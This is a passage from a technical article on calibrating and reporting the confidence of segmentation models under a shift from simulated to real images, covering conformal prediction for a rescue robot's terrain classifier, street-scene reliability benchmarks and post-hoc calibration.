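where $C(X)$ is the set and α is the permitted miss rate, here 0.1. It requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. The new example's score then has the same chance of taking any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it lies within the first 90 at least 90 per cent of the time. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. But the guarantee is only an average: sets that contain the truth for 98 per cent of road pixels and 18 per cent of sign pixels still reach 90 per cent overall if nine pixels in ten are road.

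Calibrating on simulated images and predicting on real ones breaks exchangeability. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, is meant to correct for this by applying importance weights to the calibration scores before setting the threshold. Its guarantee depends on correct weights, overlap between the two sets of images, and the same labelling rule for both.

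Those conditions seemed unlikely to hold for the rescue robot. Argüello Ron and colleagues estimated the weights from the mean and spread of each image's red, green and blue values. These six numbers separated simulated from real images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Correct weights average 1 over the simulated images, but the estimated weights had a median of 0.07 and never exceeded 0.41, which suggests that the simulated images covered very little of the range of the real ones.

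### Why the sets contained all five classes

Split and weighted conformal prediction both returned all five of the classifier's outputs, including background, for every patch at coverage targets of 80, 90 and 95 per cent. These sets always contain the correct output, but a robot can't use them to identify what is in a patch.

The prediction sets included every class because the classifier was extremely confident. When the top class has a probability of almost exactly 1, the running total of probabilities is already 1 at the first class, so the score is 1 whether the true class ranks first or last. Of the 16,673 calibration scores, 87 per cent were within a ten-millionth of 1, so any coverage target above about 13 per cent put the threshold at 1. No running total exceeds 1, so no class was excluded. Weighting couldn't change this, because even the most favourable combination of the fitted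 weights would have put only 61 per cent of the total weight below the tied scores.

A different score would have helped only partly. The classifier was wrong on about 40 per cent of patches, and it was usually almost certain of its wrong answers. To contain the true class 90 per cent of the time, a prediction set must therefore often include classes to which the classifier gives almost no probability.

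Dividing the logits by a temperature before building the sets broke most of the ties. At the 90 per cent target, the sets then contained the true class for 93.0 per cent of real patches but only 86.2 per cent of simulated ones. Both kinds of patch had about four classes per set on average. At the 95 per cent target, the sets still contained all five classes.

### The online version and its feedback

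Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the sets as it goes. After each prediction, it checks whether the set contained the true class and updates its working miss rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here err is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size, 0.01 in the study. With a target miss rate of 0.1, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger. Each hit raises it by 0.001, which makes them smaller. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

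The method escaped the tied scores because sets with all five classes never miss, and each patch without a miss raises the working rate by 0.001. Once the working rate passes about 0.87, the threshold falls below the ties and the sets shrink. Misses then push the threshold back up. The long-run miss rate stays close to the target even without exchangeability, because the working rate stays roughly between 0 and 1. Over the 10,413 real patches that followed a warm-up period, the number of misses can therefore differ from the target by at most about 0.9/0.01 = 90, or 0.9 per cent of patches.

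In the study, the sets contained the true class for 90.7 per cent of these patches and had 3.5 classes on average. A random rule would do slightly better than these sets, which Argüello Ron and colleagues call informative. Background was never the true class in this test, so a set of all four terrain classes always contained the truth. The random rule would show all four on 78 per cent of patches, chosen at random, and only the classifier's top class on the rest. Its sets would contain the truth 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.581 = 90.8 per cent of the time and have 0.78 × 4 + 0.22 = 3.3 classes on average. The online method controlled how often the sets missed the true class, but their sizes give little evidence that it identified the difficult patches.

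The method also needs the true class after each prediction. A benchmark includes it, but a robot in a collapsed building usually can't get it. The robot might learn something about a patch of ground by walking over it, but only later and only for ground it judged safe enough to cross. A team with thousands of labelled real patches could also use them to calibrate split conformal prediction without simulated images.

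### Reliability tests on street scenes

Studies of street scenes cover more models and more kinds of shift, but mostly start from models trained on real photographs. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation: Are We on the Right Track?* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tested many segmentation models on natural shifts, including bad weather and Indian streets. Newer models were much more accurate under a shift but not much better calibrated. Corrections that depend on an image's content improved calibration, especially under strong shifts, along with misclassification detection. Such a correction can lower confidence more on difficult images than on easy ones, which a single temperature can't do directly.

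In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation: Can We Use Synthetic Data?*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues asked whether generated images can replace real ones in these tests. They trained an image generator based on Stable Diffusion to draw street scenes from Cityscapes label maps, then added words such as "snow" or "night" to its prompts. Each generated image follows a known label map, so it needs no new annotation. Their images are part of BRAVO, a benchmark for the reliability of segmentation models.

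They tested 40 models trained on real Cityscapes images. The first two columns of numbers give the correlation between the models' mIoU on real images of each shift and their mIoU on ordinary Cityscapes photographs (first column) or generated images (second column). The last column gives the number of models whose ECE on those real images fell after temperature scaling fitted on generated ones.

| Shift | Correlation, Cityscapes | Correlation, generated | Models with lower ECE |
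|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.78 | 0.71 | 29 of 40 |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 37 of 40 |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | 40 of 40 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 38 of 40 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 36 of 40 |

Generated images were most useful under the strongest shifts, where ordinary test scores were weak predictors of which model would do best. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable comparison. A larger generator raised the correlation for India to 0.93, so the weak result there may partly reflect image quality. For calibration, real images of the shift still worked better than generated ones, and the count of improved models doesn't show how much their ECE fell.

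These results support fitting a temperature on images that imitate the target, which a fixed simulator may not produce. But the generator was trained on labelled Cityscapes photographs. A team without labelled real images would have to train it on simulated label maps and images, which Loiseau and colleagues didn't test.

A correction can also damage the segmentation. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested corrections on Cityscapes images whose appearance had been strongly altered. One correction, applied to the averaged predictions of several networks, changed the predicted class of 11.1 per cent of pixels. The resulting Dice score, a measure of overlap similar to mIoU, was 57.7. Another correction left the predicted classes unchanged, with a Dice score of 68.2, and still improved most calibration measures. Averaging the networks' predictions improved segmentation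 but didn't reliably fix calibration.

### What to report about confidence on real images

A sound report starts with the model's training data, whether the team adapted the model to real images, and which images and labels they used to fit any correction. The final test needs hand-labeled real photographs that the team did not use in any of those steps.

Reports of accuracy and ECE should also give the emission coverage (the share of pixels scored) and the rule for leaving pixels out. If coverage differs between simulated and real images, the team can also compare equal shares, such as the most confident 1 per cent of pixels in each. Argüello Ron and colleagues argue that the accuracy and transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act are workable only if developers disclose calibration and coverage along with accuracy.

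For object detectors, Deshmukh and colleagues recommend reporting a separate figure for each stage: the share of objects with a proposed box, classification accuracy when the boxes are correct, the position error of matched boxes, and ECE on the target.

An evaluation should also report the mean confidence of mistakes and a ranking score, such as AUROC or PRR, that measures how well uncertainty separates errors from correct predictions. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) counts both calibration and how well uncertainty identifies errors as parts of reliability. For street scenes, these scores should also be reported for each class.

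A team that corrected its model's confidence should report all these figures, including accuracy, from before and after the correction. For prediction sets, it should report their average size, the share that contain the true label, and the result of a simple rule at the same coverage. It should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole images, or whole drives if neighbouring frames show the same street, and train the model several times to measure how much the results vary between training runs.
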